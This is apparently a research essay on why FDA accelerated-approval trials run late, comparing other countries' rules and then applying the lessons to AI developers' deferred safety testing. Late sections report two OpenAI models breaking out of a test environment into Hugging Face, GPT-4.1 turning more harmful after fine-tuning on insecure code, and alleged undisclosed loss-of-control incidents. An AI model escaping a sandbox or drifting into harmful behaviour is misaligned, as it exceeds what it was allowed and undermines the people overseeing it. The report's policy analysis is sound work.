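Midodrine's approval remained provisional after the trials. In October 2019 the FDA ruled that ProAmatine, by then off the market, had not left for reasons of safety or effectiveness. The ruling allowed the agency to approve more generic versions, according to FDA's *Determination That PROAMATINE (Midodrine Hydrochloride) Tablets*. In May 2026 the FDA still listed midodrine among the accelerated approvals that had not converted. The list gives March 31, 2015, as the original due date for the study, although the approval letter had estimated that the trials would finish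 by about 2000. Drugs can stay on the list until the agency updates a label or publishes a notice, but more than 12 years have passed since the second trial ended.

### The Avastin hearing

The FDA carried out one contested withdrawal, which officials remember as a warning. In 2008 the agency gave Genentech accelerated approval to sell Avastin (bevacizumab), already on the market for other cancers, for breast cancer that had spread. Genentech ran the required studies fairly promptly, but the FDA concluded that they didn't confirm the benefit and moved to withdraw the approval for breast cancer. Genentech and many patients disagreed.

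The regulations provided for a quick, informal hearing in such cases, but the FDA chose a procedure that resembles a trial. It put a firewall between the drug reviewers who wanted the withdrawal and Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, who would decide. The reviewers had to argue their case in public against Genentech, and each side could challenge the other's evidence. Hamburg said this protected the independence of the decision, but the procedure also took far more of the agency's time.

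Patients, families and others sent more than 400 submissions before the hearing opened on June 28, 2011. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, told Pharmalot that the agency had seen adversarial testimony before, but that the vitriol was new. Some witnesses apparently insulted others.

Genentech proposed to keep the approval while it ran a new 480-patient trial. The final report would have come no earlier than late 2016, according to HBW Insight. FDA officials doubted that the company could enroll American patients if the breast cancer use stayed on the label. They also thought the trial was unlikely to reproduce the benefit that had won the approval. Accepting the plan would have given Genentech at least five more years of sales for a use that had already failed its test. Researchers warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about the precedent the FDA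 would set by giving in to public pressure, The Hospitalist reported.

Hamburg ordered the withdrawal in November 2011, in a 69-page decision that addressed patients directly and at length. The fight was bitter even though Avastin stayed on sale for its other uses. One official told Herder that "it was Armageddon" and that the action had been "bloody" but worthwhile.

Herder found that officials disagreed about whether the agency would force another withdrawal. After Avastin, the agency seemed to prefer giving sponsors several chances to withdraw a drug themselves, with a public hearing as the last resort. The midodrine agreement, which Pink Sheet reported under the headline "Not The Next Avastin?", fits this pattern.

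### What happens after a trial fails

Midodrine and Avastin are famous because they were unusual, so a full count of failed trials is a better guide to what the FDA normally does. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) covers every accelerated approval outside cancer from 1992 to May 2018. Of the 57 approved uses, 43 had converted to regular approval by early 2022. Eight uses had at least one confirmatory trial that failed to verify the benefit. The FDA withdrew one of the eight, a combination antibiotic for resistant infections, 11 years and 4 months after approving it.

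The one-in-eight figure sounds worse than it is, because three of the other uses converted after different confirmatory trials succeeded, which is a sensible outcome. A fourth, for the tuberculosis drug rifapentine, converted because the drug proved equivalent to an existing treatment, although the trial was meant to show that it was better. The remaining three uses had neither converted nor been withdrawn. They were for midodrine; mafenide acetate, which prevents infection in burn patients with skin grafts; and Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, which the FDA did not order off the market until 2023, four years after its trial failed.

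The agency didn't usually ignore failed trials when it had other evidence in a drug's favor. When it had no such evidence, it took many years to act or didn't act at all. The study includes only four uses without other evidence, so it can't show how often this happens, but the delays are too long to be explained by ordinary paperwork.

The record in cancer has changed much more. Herder cites a review of the program's first 25 years, when only five of 93 accelerated approvals for cancers and blood diseases ended in withdrawal, or one every five years. Another 16 cancer uses left the market in roughly 2021 and 2022, or about eight a year, when the program was under much closer scrutiny.

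This is good evidence that the FDA can remove unproven uses when it decides to. The number of approvals old enough to have failed had also grown, but not nearly enough to explain the increase in withdrawals. The agency forced only the Avastin withdrawal. Sponsors made the rest voluntarily, though a voluntary withdrawal can mean that the FDA asked first and the company saw no point in fighting.

Cancer may also be where sponsors have least to lose, since many keep selling the drug for other uses and doctors can still prescribe it for the one that has gone. Shire had only one approved use for midodrine, and its patients had nothing else to switch to. (This is a guess about why the two fields differ, since nobody seems to have tested it.)

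Pazdur, the FDA cancer official, argued that withdrawals are a sign that accelerated approval is working. According to In Vivo's *Avastin's Breast Cancer Claim*, he said that if every drug approved this way later succeeded, the agency would be using the pathway too cautiously. On this view, the FDA should approve some drugs that will fail, but it can justify this only if it later removes them.

### Making withdrawal easier

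The 2022 reform shortened the procedure. A sponsor no longer has a right to the kind of hearing that Genentech got. It now gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The public can comment, and the sponsor can ask for a meeting of outside advisers. Herder doubts that this will keep politics out, because an advisers' meeting can in effect become a public hearing. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the agency has nevertheless removed at least one drug since the reform, a multiple myeloma treatment whose trials had failed.

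Another bill would have ended accelerated approvals automatically after five years unless the sponsor had confirmed the benefit. Some other countries have similar rules. An automatic limit reverses the asymmetry, because officials would have to act to keep a drug on the market rather than to remove it. It would have ended midodrine's approval in 2001, when Shire still faced no competition and had a strong reason to run the trial.

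Congress dropped the idea, and there is a reasonable argument against it. Omae and colleagues estimate that the median non-cancer approval took almost four and a half years to convert to full approval, so a strict five-year limit would have removed many drugs that later proved effective.

Herder would rather give the decision to an independent scientific body, and there is a precedent. In the 1960s the FDA had to decide which of the drugs it had approved before 1962 worked. It enlisted the National Academy of Sciences, which organized 180 specialists into 30 panels. By the early 1980s the program had assessed more than 3,400 drugs, although the FDA still made the final decisions. Reviewing many drugs under the same rules probably made it harder for any one company to claim that the agency had singled it out.

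### When keeping the drug is right

A failed trial doesn't prove that a drug is useless, and how much weight it deserves depends on the quality of the trial. This gives the FDA a better defense for leaving the drug on the market than fear of a dispute.

Suppose that before its confirmatory trial, a drug has a 60 percent chance of working, and the trial then finds no benefit. If the trial had a 90 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, the chance that the drug works falls to about 13 percent. If the trial had only a 50 percent chance, the figure falls to about 43 percent. Many patients would reasonably take a 43 percent chance if their disease were serious and had no other treatment, and the drug's side effects were mild.

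The lung cancer drug Iressa is the best example of why regulators leave unproven products on the market. The FDA approved it in 2003 because it shrank tumors in about 10 percent of patients, but the next year a trial with 1,700 patients found that it didn't prolong survival. The agency left it available to people who were already taking it and whose doctors thought it was helping, and directed new patients to two other drugs that had been shown to lengthen life. FDA officials told GAO that Iressa might still work for some patients. Researchers later found that it works well against tumors with particular mutations, and the FDA approved it for those patients in 2015.

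The Iressa compromise also fits the asymmetry closely, because it denied the drug only to people who had never taken it. That may be the most humane way to end a product's use, and it avoids most of the opposition, but it requires a better alternative for new patients. Midodrine had no such alternative in 2010. In 2014 the FDA approved a competitor, Northera, for some patients with the same condition, which weakened the argument that midodrine was irreplaceable. But Northera also received only accelerated approval, and it was still on the list of unconverted drugs in May 2026.

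This defense justifies keeping a drug on sale after a weak trial, but not leaving unresolved whether the drug works. Patients need that answer even more when they have no other treatment. If regulators routinely excused failures in weak trials, sponsors would also have another reason to choose weak trials.

### When the evidence is of harm

The FDA told GAO that it would weigh each case individually unless a trial raised clear safety concerns. That implies it would act faster on harm than on a lack of benefit, and sometimes it has. McGuireWoods mentions a sickle cell drug that left the market worldwide in 2024 after data showed more deaths and complications among treated patients.

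The agency adds warnings to drugs more often than it withdraws them. Omae and colleagues found no withdrawals for safety reasons among the 57 non-cancer uses they studied, but 27 of those uses gained new or revised warnings of the most serious kind. Few people oppose a warning because it leaves the drug available and only reduces the sponsor's sales somewhat.

In June 2024 the FDA gave Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, regular approval for patients who can walk, although the confirmatory trial had missed its main goal. It gave the therapy accelerated approval for patients who can't walk. In 2025 two boys who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment, and that July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first but agreed three days later. Families who wanted the therapy objected to the halt. A week after Sarepta agreed, the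 FDA let shipments resume for patients who can walk. In November it limited the approval to those patients and added its most serious warning.

The agency acted within months of the deaths, far faster than it has ever acted after a trial failed to show benefit. But its first step was only a request, and sales resumed for most of the market within days. Only the group of patients in which the deaths had occurred lost access permanently.

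An unfinished safety study doesn't prompt this kind of action, because the fast withdrawal procedure covers only accelerated approvals. To withdraw most other drugs, the FDA needs evidence of danger, which the missing study was supposed to provide. The Tavneos safety study was far from fully enrolled, so the agency had to judge the drug's effect on the liver largely from reports of individual cases.

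## How the four mechanisms combine and which matters most

When a regulator rarely withdraws products, a sponsor risks little by missing a deadline, but it also risks less from a bad result. In the earlier payoff model, k is the penalty for delay and q is the chance of withdrawal after a failed trial. When both are close to zero, a sponsor that never finishes its study saves little beyond the cost of running it. Sponsors gain most from delay when the regulator removes products after failed trials but tolerates sponsors that never report results.

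### Failed trials and missing trials

The drug in the earlier hypothetical example earns $200 million a year for ten years, and its $100 million trial of benefit has a 60 percent chance of success. Suppose the trial is due in year four, and let m be the chance that the regulator withdraws the drug at that point if there is no result. (This threat is one form of the penalty k.) Compared with finishing on time, a sponsor that never finishes gains

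c + [(1 − p)q − m]R(T − t)

| Chance of withdrawal after a failed trial | Chance of withdrawal after a missing trial | Sponsor's gain from never finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $100 million |
| 50% | 0% | $340 million |
| 100% | 0% | $580 million |
| 14% | 14% | About zero |
| 50% | 50% | A loss of $260 million |

A regulator that gets tougher only on failed trials therefore gives sponsors more reason not to finish. If it treated missing trials like failed ones, even a 14 percent chance of withdrawal would make finishing worthwhile, because a sponsor that finishes has a 60 percent chance of eliminating the threat.

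The FDA's crackdown on cancer drugs mainly targeted those whose confirmatory trials had failed. *Lessons from Canada's notice of compliance with conditions policy* (McPhail, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agency's outside advisers met for three days in April 2021 to discuss several such drugs. Sponsors gave up 16 cancer uses in roughly 2021 and 2022. Under the model, other sponsors with doubtful drugs would then have stalled more if nothing else had changed. The share of overdue confirmatory trials seems to have fallen instead, but Congress tightened the rules on late trials in 2022, so these figures don't test the prediction.

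Robles, in *The Accelerated Approval Program*, argues that the FDA can't credibly threaten to withdraw a drug just because its trial is late. The agency approved the drug because it was reasonably likely to help people with few alternatives, and a late trial isn't evidence against that. The sponsor knows that if it misses the deadline, the FDA will probably decide that patients should keep the drug.

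Robles instead proposes ending a sponsor's exclusivity when its trial is late. That would cost the sponsor money without taking the drug from patients, so it would raise k and leave q unchanged. But exclusivity lasts only five years for a new conventional drug, and the median confirmatory trial is due after 3.5 years, so many sponsors would have little exclusivity left to lose. Ending exclusivity could also make the trial less likely, because once generic copies are on sale, no single company gains much by paying for a study, as happened with midodrine.

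### How delay feeds itself

The causes also strengthen one another over time. Suppose 10,000 people have a chronic disease, and each year a fifth of those not yet taking a new drug start on it. After one year, 8,000 people could still join a placebo trial without giving up the drug. After five years only about 3,300 could, and the other 6,700 may object if the regulator proposes withdrawing it.

Trouble with enrollment can also make a sponsor more afraid of the result. Say the drug has a 75 percent chance of working and the trial would detect a real benefit 80 percent of the time, which gives the 60 percent chance of success in the example. If 30 percent of the control group gets the drug elsewhere, the trial detects a real benefit only half the time, and the chance of success falls to about 38 percent. With a 50 percent chance of withdrawal after failure and none after a missing trial, the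 gain from never finishing rises from $340 million to $475 million. So even a sponsor that believes in its drug has more reason to avoid the trial. (In a study of harm, contamination makes a reassuring result more likely, so it reduces the fear.)

This spiral eventually stops because a bad result threatens fewer years of sales as generic competition approaches. With one profitable year left, failure would cost the sponsor in the example an expected $40 million, less than the cost of the trial. By then the sponsor is mostly indifferent, so patients are no better off.

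Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, shows how the delays add up. Robles reports that the drug's confirmatory trial ran three years late. After the FDA concluded there wasn't enough evidence that the drug worked, the sponsor refused to withdraw it and asked for a hearing, which took another three years to arrange. The hearing lasted three days and involved 15 advisers and a file of 241 documents.

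### The reasons on record

The FDA has repeatedly had to explain why studies are late, and patient enrollment is one of the main reasons it gives. The most detailed account is the *Postmarketing Commitments Study Final Report* (2008), which the agency commissioned from a contractor. It covers 743 commitments attached to products approved in fiscal years 2002 through 2005. Many were studies of harm, dosing or drug interactions. The report excludes confirmatory trials and required pediatric studies.

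By December 2006, 91 of the commitments were delayed. The most common reason was difficulty enrolling patients, which accounted for 29 percent of the delays. Another common reason was that study plans were late or the FDA hadn't accepted them.

These reasons came from interviews with FDA reviewers, who had generally not asked the sponsors why their studies were late. The categories also describe events, not motives. A sponsor might submit its plan late because it is short of staff, sees no profit in the study or fears the result, and all three would look the same in the contractor's chart.

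Some reviewers suspected that weak enforcement made sponsors less punctual. But 14 of the 18 sponsors that the FDA's contractor interviewed said stronger enforcement wouldn't change how they handled their commitments, because these were already a high priority. Their answers are weak evidence, since few companies would tell an FDA contractor that their commitments were a low priority.

The contractor's comparisons between studies are more useful than the interviews. Toxicology studies that needed no patients were rarely delayed, although they can also reveal safety problems. If sponsors' fear of finding such problems were the main cause of delay, these studies should have been late more often. But they are also simpler than clinical studies and probably cheaper, so this comparison can't separate the effect of enrollment from that of cost.

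The FDA's timing mattered too. When the agency told sponsors about a commitment early in its review, 84 percent of the studies were finished or on schedule. When it waited until the final phase, sometimes only days before the decision, the figure was 65 percent. Sponsors said they usually agreed to the late requests to get approval on time, and that this sometimes led to studies that were hard to carry out. The FDA has the most leverage just before approval, but that is a bad time to start designing a study.

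GAO's 2009 audit covered confirmatory trials, which the contractor had left out. According to its summary, reprinted by PharmaGossip (2009), the 90 applications approved on surrogate endpoints came with 144 required studies. By December 2008, the FDA had classed 64 percent of these studies as closed, including some it had decided were no longer needed or feasible.

In 2022, 30 years after accelerated approval began, the FDA was reporting delayed confirmatory trials for about two dozen approvals. Pink Sheet's *Excuses, Excuses* says COVID-19 was a factor in some of the delays, but the pandemic can't explain the backlog that GAO had found more than a decade earlier.

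All these explanations emphasize enrollment over motive. A sponsor can admit to a shortage of patients without embarrassment, and the FDA can accept that explanation without punishing anyone. Nobody has a similar reason to report fear, so its absence from the list is weak evidence about how common it is.

### Europe's yearly renewals

Comparing approval rules across countries provides evidence that doesn't depend on what companies say about themselves. In Europe, a conditional approval expires after one year, and sponsors must keep renewing it until they have met their obligations. American accelerated approval has no expiry date. If the threat of expiry were enough to get studies done, European studies should finish on time more often than American ones.

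*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis, 2020) compared 21 cancer drug uses that European and American regulators had both considered. The studies required after approval mostly tested benefit, though some also examined safety. By December 2018, after a median of about seven years, 61 percent of the obligations attached to European conditional approvals had been late or were behind schedule, compared with 40 percent for American accelerated approvals. Sponsors had met all their obligations for 13 of the 15 American accelerated approvals, while only 5 of the 10 European conditional approvals had become regular ones.

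The two regulators asked for different things, and only 2 of the 43 studies served both, so the comparison doesn't show that yearly renewal makes sponsors slower. The researchers also counted five obligations as met on time when the FDA had in fact released sponsors from them. Leaving those out would raise the American figure to about half, by a rough calculation that assumes all five belonged to accelerated approvals.

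Difficulty enrolling patients may explain some of the remaining gap. In Europe, 87 percent of the obligations involved patients like those who could already get the drug on prescription, compared with 59 percent in the United States. Two of the drugs still had only conditional approval in Europe after slow recruitment. But European regulators more often accepted studies without a randomized control group, which should be easier to fill.

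The comparison shows that an expiry date achieves little if the regulator routinely renews the approval. Europe's rule gives officials a yearly chance to remove a drug, but they face the same pressure from patients and doctors as officials elsewhere.

Ponatinib, a leukemia drug in the same sample, is a rare case where the comparison bears on harm. Europe gave it regular approval based on a trial with no control group. The FDA saw a possible safety problem in the same trial, granted only accelerated approval and required a randomized study. Researchers had to stop that study early because patients on ponatinib had more adverse events. The drug temporarily left the American market and returned with a narrower use. European regulators reviewed the new evidence and decided the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks, but they had that evidence only because the FDA had required the study.

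### Canada's lingering conditions

Canada's conditional approvals continue until the regulator, Health Canada, ends them. McPhail and colleagues examined 148 approvals granted from 1998 to 2021, mostly for cancer drugs. By June 2022, sponsors had met the conditions for 76 of them, in a median of just under three years. But in May 2022, 25 drugs had been on conditional approval for at least four years (elsewhere the paper says at least three). These conditions mainly concern trials of the drugs' benefits.

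Late starts explain little of this. Of the 174 trials with a known start date, 159 had begun before Canada approved the drug. An early start may speed up a trial, as the American figures suggest, but it doesn't guarantee that the conditions will be lifted within a few years.

Not all of the 25 drugs lagged because their sponsors stalled. About a quarter of the drugs with conditions still in place had at least one confirmatory trial listed as complete, and at least five uses had already gained full approval in the United States. The FDA converted its approval of the lung cancer drug ceritinib in May 2017, but Canada still listed its approval as conditional in August 2021. Health Canada may have been slow to review the results or update its records.

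The best evidence on the regulator's role comes from three uses of cancer drugs that companies voluntarily withdrew in the United States because trials failed to confirm a benefit. All three were still authorized in Canada in August 2021. The drugs and companies were the same, so the difference was probably due to how much pressure each regulator applied. Timing might also explain it, because the American withdrawals were recent.

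Health Canada had suspended only three of the 148 approvals, two of them after evidence of harm. One drug increased deaths among men with prostate cancer, and the other raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Japan's expiring approvals

Japan has the strictest limit. Since 2014 it has been able to approve regenerative products, such as cell and gene therapies, for up to seven years on limited evidence that they work. The sponsor must apply again before the deadline or the approval lapses. Three products have reached that deadline.

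| Product | Treatment for | First approval | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet | Severe heart failure | September 2015 | Five years, extended to eight | Refused in July 2024 |
| Collategene | Ulcers caused by blocked arteries | March 2019 | Five years | Lapsed in June 2024 |
| Stemirac | Spinal cord injury | December 2018 | Seven years | Full approval in November 2026 |

HeartSheet, a sheet of muscle cells that surgeons place on the heart, won time-limited approval in Japan after a study of seven patients, none of whose hearts pumped better after treatment. According to Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) in *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*, the government extended the time limit by three years because the sponsor, Terumo, had too few patients. Terumo eventually compared 49 treated patients with 102 others and couldn't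 show that the product delayed death from heart disease. The government refused full approval, and Terumo stopped selling HeartSheet the day after the refusal was announced.

Enrollment was a real obstacle here. The plan called for 60 treated patients and 120 controls, but halfway through the original five years Terumo had recruited fewer than ten, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*. The study was limited because few people were receiving the treatment at all, not because patients were getting it elsewhere.

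Collategene's sponsor withdrew its application for full approval. Data collected after the product went on sale hadn't reproduced the earlier trial results, according to the Japanese news report *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初* (春夏冬, 2026).

Stemirac is the only one of the three to succeed. Its sponsor, Nipro, applied for full approval six weeks before the limit. A government panel endorsed the product in a closed meeting in October 2026, and Pharma Japan reported the full approval the next month. Nipro had compared treated patients with patients from outside the study, but by mid-October it hadn't published the results, so it is hard to judge whether Stemirac passed a demanding test.

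The limits did force decisions. None of the three products stayed on the market for decades with its benefit unverified, as midodrine did. But the sponsors of HeartSheet and Stemirac used nearly all the time they had, and the government took about ten months after each limit to reach a decision. Terumo was still selling HeartSheet while it waited for the decision. In practice the limit is a deadline for applying, and a government can move it.

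Japan's record is weaker evidence about popular drugs, because HeartSheet had so few users that its removal was unlikely to provoke much opposition. The Japanese system also doesn't have to persuade patients to accept a placebo, because it follows people who receive the product and compares them with others who don't. Those groups may differ in ways that a randomized trial would have balanced. Five more products reach their time limits between 2028 and 2032. If one of them is widely used but fails its study, it would be a better test of whether the system can remove a popular product.

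### Ranking the causes

For trials of benefit, the loss of leverage at approval is the most likely main cause of delay. Sponsors do run trials after approval when new sales depend on them. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012 without requiring further studies. Of the trials that followed, 61 percent tested new uses and 20 percent tested the drug in a wider group of patients. Few companies tested the use they were already selling the drug for. Money doesn't fully explain this, because recruiting is also easier for a new use, for which patients can't get the drug as readily. But sponsors also act when a regulator puts existing sales at risk. Shire ran its midodrine trials after the FDA proposed a withdrawal, and Japanese sponsors applied as their limits approached.

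Enrollment is the second most important mechanism. Gilenya and HeartSheet show that a shortage of patients can delay a study for years, and contamination can weaken the results even of a fully enrolled study. But enrollment can't explain why some trials haven't opened, and FDA reviewers blamed it for fewer than a third of the delayed commitments, although it was the easiest reason to give.

Regulators' reluctance to withdraw products is harder to rank because it works through the other causes. If regulators would not withdraw a product for either a failed or a missing trial, the sponsor in the example would save only the $100 million cost of the study by never finishing it. Reluctance does the most damage when regulators withdraw products for failed trials but not for missing ones, and the FDA's record on cancer drugs suggests that it has done this. Reluctance also explains why products stay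 on sale after a trial has failed, a problem that would remain even if sponsors finished every trial on time.

There isn't enough evidence to rank fear of a bad result against the other mechanisms. In the example, when failure brings a 50 percent chance of withdrawal, avoiding a bad result is worth $240 million to the sponsor, more than twice the cost of the trial. That is a reason to take fear seriously, but the numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence of sponsors' motives. A regulator could gather more by offering to pay for overdue trials and seeing which sponsors refused.

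This order may not hold for studies of harm, which none of the country comparisons counts separately. The Canadian suspensions suggest that regulators are more willing to act on evidence of harm than on a failed trial of benefit. A sponsor therefore faces a higher q with an unfinished safety study than with an unfinished trial of benefit, while the penalty for lateness may be just as small.

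## Whether AI developers lose their reasons to test after release

A drug sponsor has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell a drug, and the agency loses most of its leverage once it approves the drug. In most countries no authority has to approve an AI model, so regulators have less leverage to lose when one is released. A developer that finishes its safety tests before release usually does so because it promised to or because it wants the results. If it releases the model before finishing the tests, it may be breaking only its own promise.

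Release still changes a safety team's position inside the company, because the team can no longer ask managers to postpone the launch. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models from months to days. One person who had tested the older GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. Nearly all of this testing is meant to find harm, and whatever a team can't finish in a few days is deferred until after release. By then the same people probably have another model to test.

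### Approval without a law

The United States has no law requiring approval of AI models, but the government has influenced releases. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register, set up a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

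Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but these events support its description.

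Developers therefore have a reason to satisfy officials before release that they didn't have in 2025. But the order focuses on a model's hacking abilities, so a developer might satisfy it without finishing other safety tests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government hadn't published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders can't check what officials ask for.

### What the law requires and when

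The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026 (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027.

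Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must complete a full assessment of the most serious risks before it puts a model on the market. By then it must also give the AI Office a Model Report.

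A developer may submit the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must already explain why the model's risks are acceptable, so the developer can use the extra time to finish the paperwork but can't properly use it to postpone the tests.

The code also has something like a postmarketing requirement. A developer must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, though it can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one in less than a month. The public may see little of these reports, since developers have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

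The Commission may also struggle to check what it receives. The evaluation unit had 36 staff as enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, according to the National Law Review. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. They must also summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three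 months or on another reasonable schedule they choose (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Davis Polk explains. The penalties below come from Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| Law | Enforceable from | Largest fine |
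|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2026 for new models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer that just meets California's revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, and the largest developers earn far more. A $1 million fine therefore gives a company little financial reason to postpone a launch, although the developer may care about the publicity. The maximum European fine equals about 11 days of revenue.

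The European and Californian rules put the main deadline at release, whereas accelerated approval puts it years afterward. A deadline at release makes sense if developers lose interest in testing once they are selling a model. But SB 53 lets developers choose most of their own tests, so a company can publish its report on time and still leave important questions unanswered.

Federal law could eventually go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills before Congress. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would create leverage like the FDA's. None of the three bills is law, and most of SAFE AI's measures would take 18 months to start.

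For now the federal government relies on pledges. Six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls in September 2026, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 but set no date for the auditors to finish. The FDA's experience suggests that a start date helps, but a company can meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract.

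### Safety reports that came late or never

Before SB 53, American developers were bound mostly by their own promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others committed to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. The clearest cases in which developers published documents late or not at all came in 2025.

| Release or promise | Date in 2025 | Safety document | Delay |
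|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research tool | February 2 | System card on February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Model card on April 16 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card | Never published |
| xAI's revised safety framework | Due May 10 | Framework on August 20 | 102 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | Model card on August 20 | 42 days |

A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. Google told TechCrunch that it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety and hadn't published a model card because the release was "experimental." Anyone could already use the model, so calling it experimental did little to reduce the risk. When Google published the card, outside experts complained that it lacked important details, including results from the tests in Google's safety framework.

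OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate system card. This reason had some merit, because OpenAI's o3 model was more capable and had its own system card. OpenAI also posted some safety results for GPT-4.1 a month after release. But a less capable model can still behave worse. Outside researchers reported that after further training on insecure computer code, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers more often than its predecessor, GPT-4o, did after the same training.

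xAI's case is harder to defend. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would revise it within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI then released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, with neither a final framework nor a model card.

Even so, these documents were weeks or months late, while confirmatory trials are often years late. Writing up tests is much quicker than enrolling patients. A few weeks can still matter, because people start using a popular model immediately and researchers want the report while deciding what to examine.

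SB 53 would now settle some of these disputes. A developer can no longer decide whether its model counts as frontier, because the definition depends on computing power. Calling a public release experimental probably wouldn't exempt it, though the law does exempt sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. GPT-4.1 might still have fallen outside the law, but we can't tell because OpenAI hasn't said how much computing power it used to train it.

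Newer complaints are more often about whether developers follow their frameworks and how soon they report incidents. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for hacking, and the Midas Project said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that its framework required these only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous, *Fortune* reported.

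That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Under the European code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Commission could not enforce the rules until the following month.

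In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models." The groups were lobbying Congress to make independent audits mandatory, and the letter doesn't show how much companies have left out.

Nobody can calculate a completion rate for AI developers' deferred evaluations comparable to the FDA's rate for postmarketing studies, because developers seldom list the tests they have left for later. Without a list, a developer can drop a test without it ever being counted as overdue.

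### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The strongest kind of promise stops the company from going ahead. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would pause training or releasing more powerful models if its safety measures hadn't kept up with the models' abilities. That gave the company's own safety staff something like the FDA's power to refuse approval. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 and no longer commits to pausing on its own.

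Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that it made little sense to stop alone while rivals kept going. The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones setting the pace. It also said the science of testing had proved too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

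The competition argument is serious. An FDA requirement applies to every company that wants to sell a similar drug, so a sponsor that waits for its results doesn't lose the market to one that skipped the trial. A developer that keeps a private promise has no such protection. But Anthropic knew about its rivals when it made the promise, and a commitment gives outsiders little assurance if the company drops it when it becomes hard to keep.

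The new policy replaces Anthropic's promise to stop with commitments to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards. This change may produce more public information but leave less to prevent a release if the findings are bad.

SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change. A developer may weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, according to DLA Piper (2025). The law may even encourage weaker promises, because a company can be fined for breaking a precise commitment and can more easily dispute that it broke a vague one. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about this kind of wording.

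### Signs that companies avoid bad findings

The most detailed evidence that a technology company halted research because of its results comes from social media. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings by American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filings, Meta began a study in 2020, called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the work and told staff that the existing media narrative about the company had tainted the findings.

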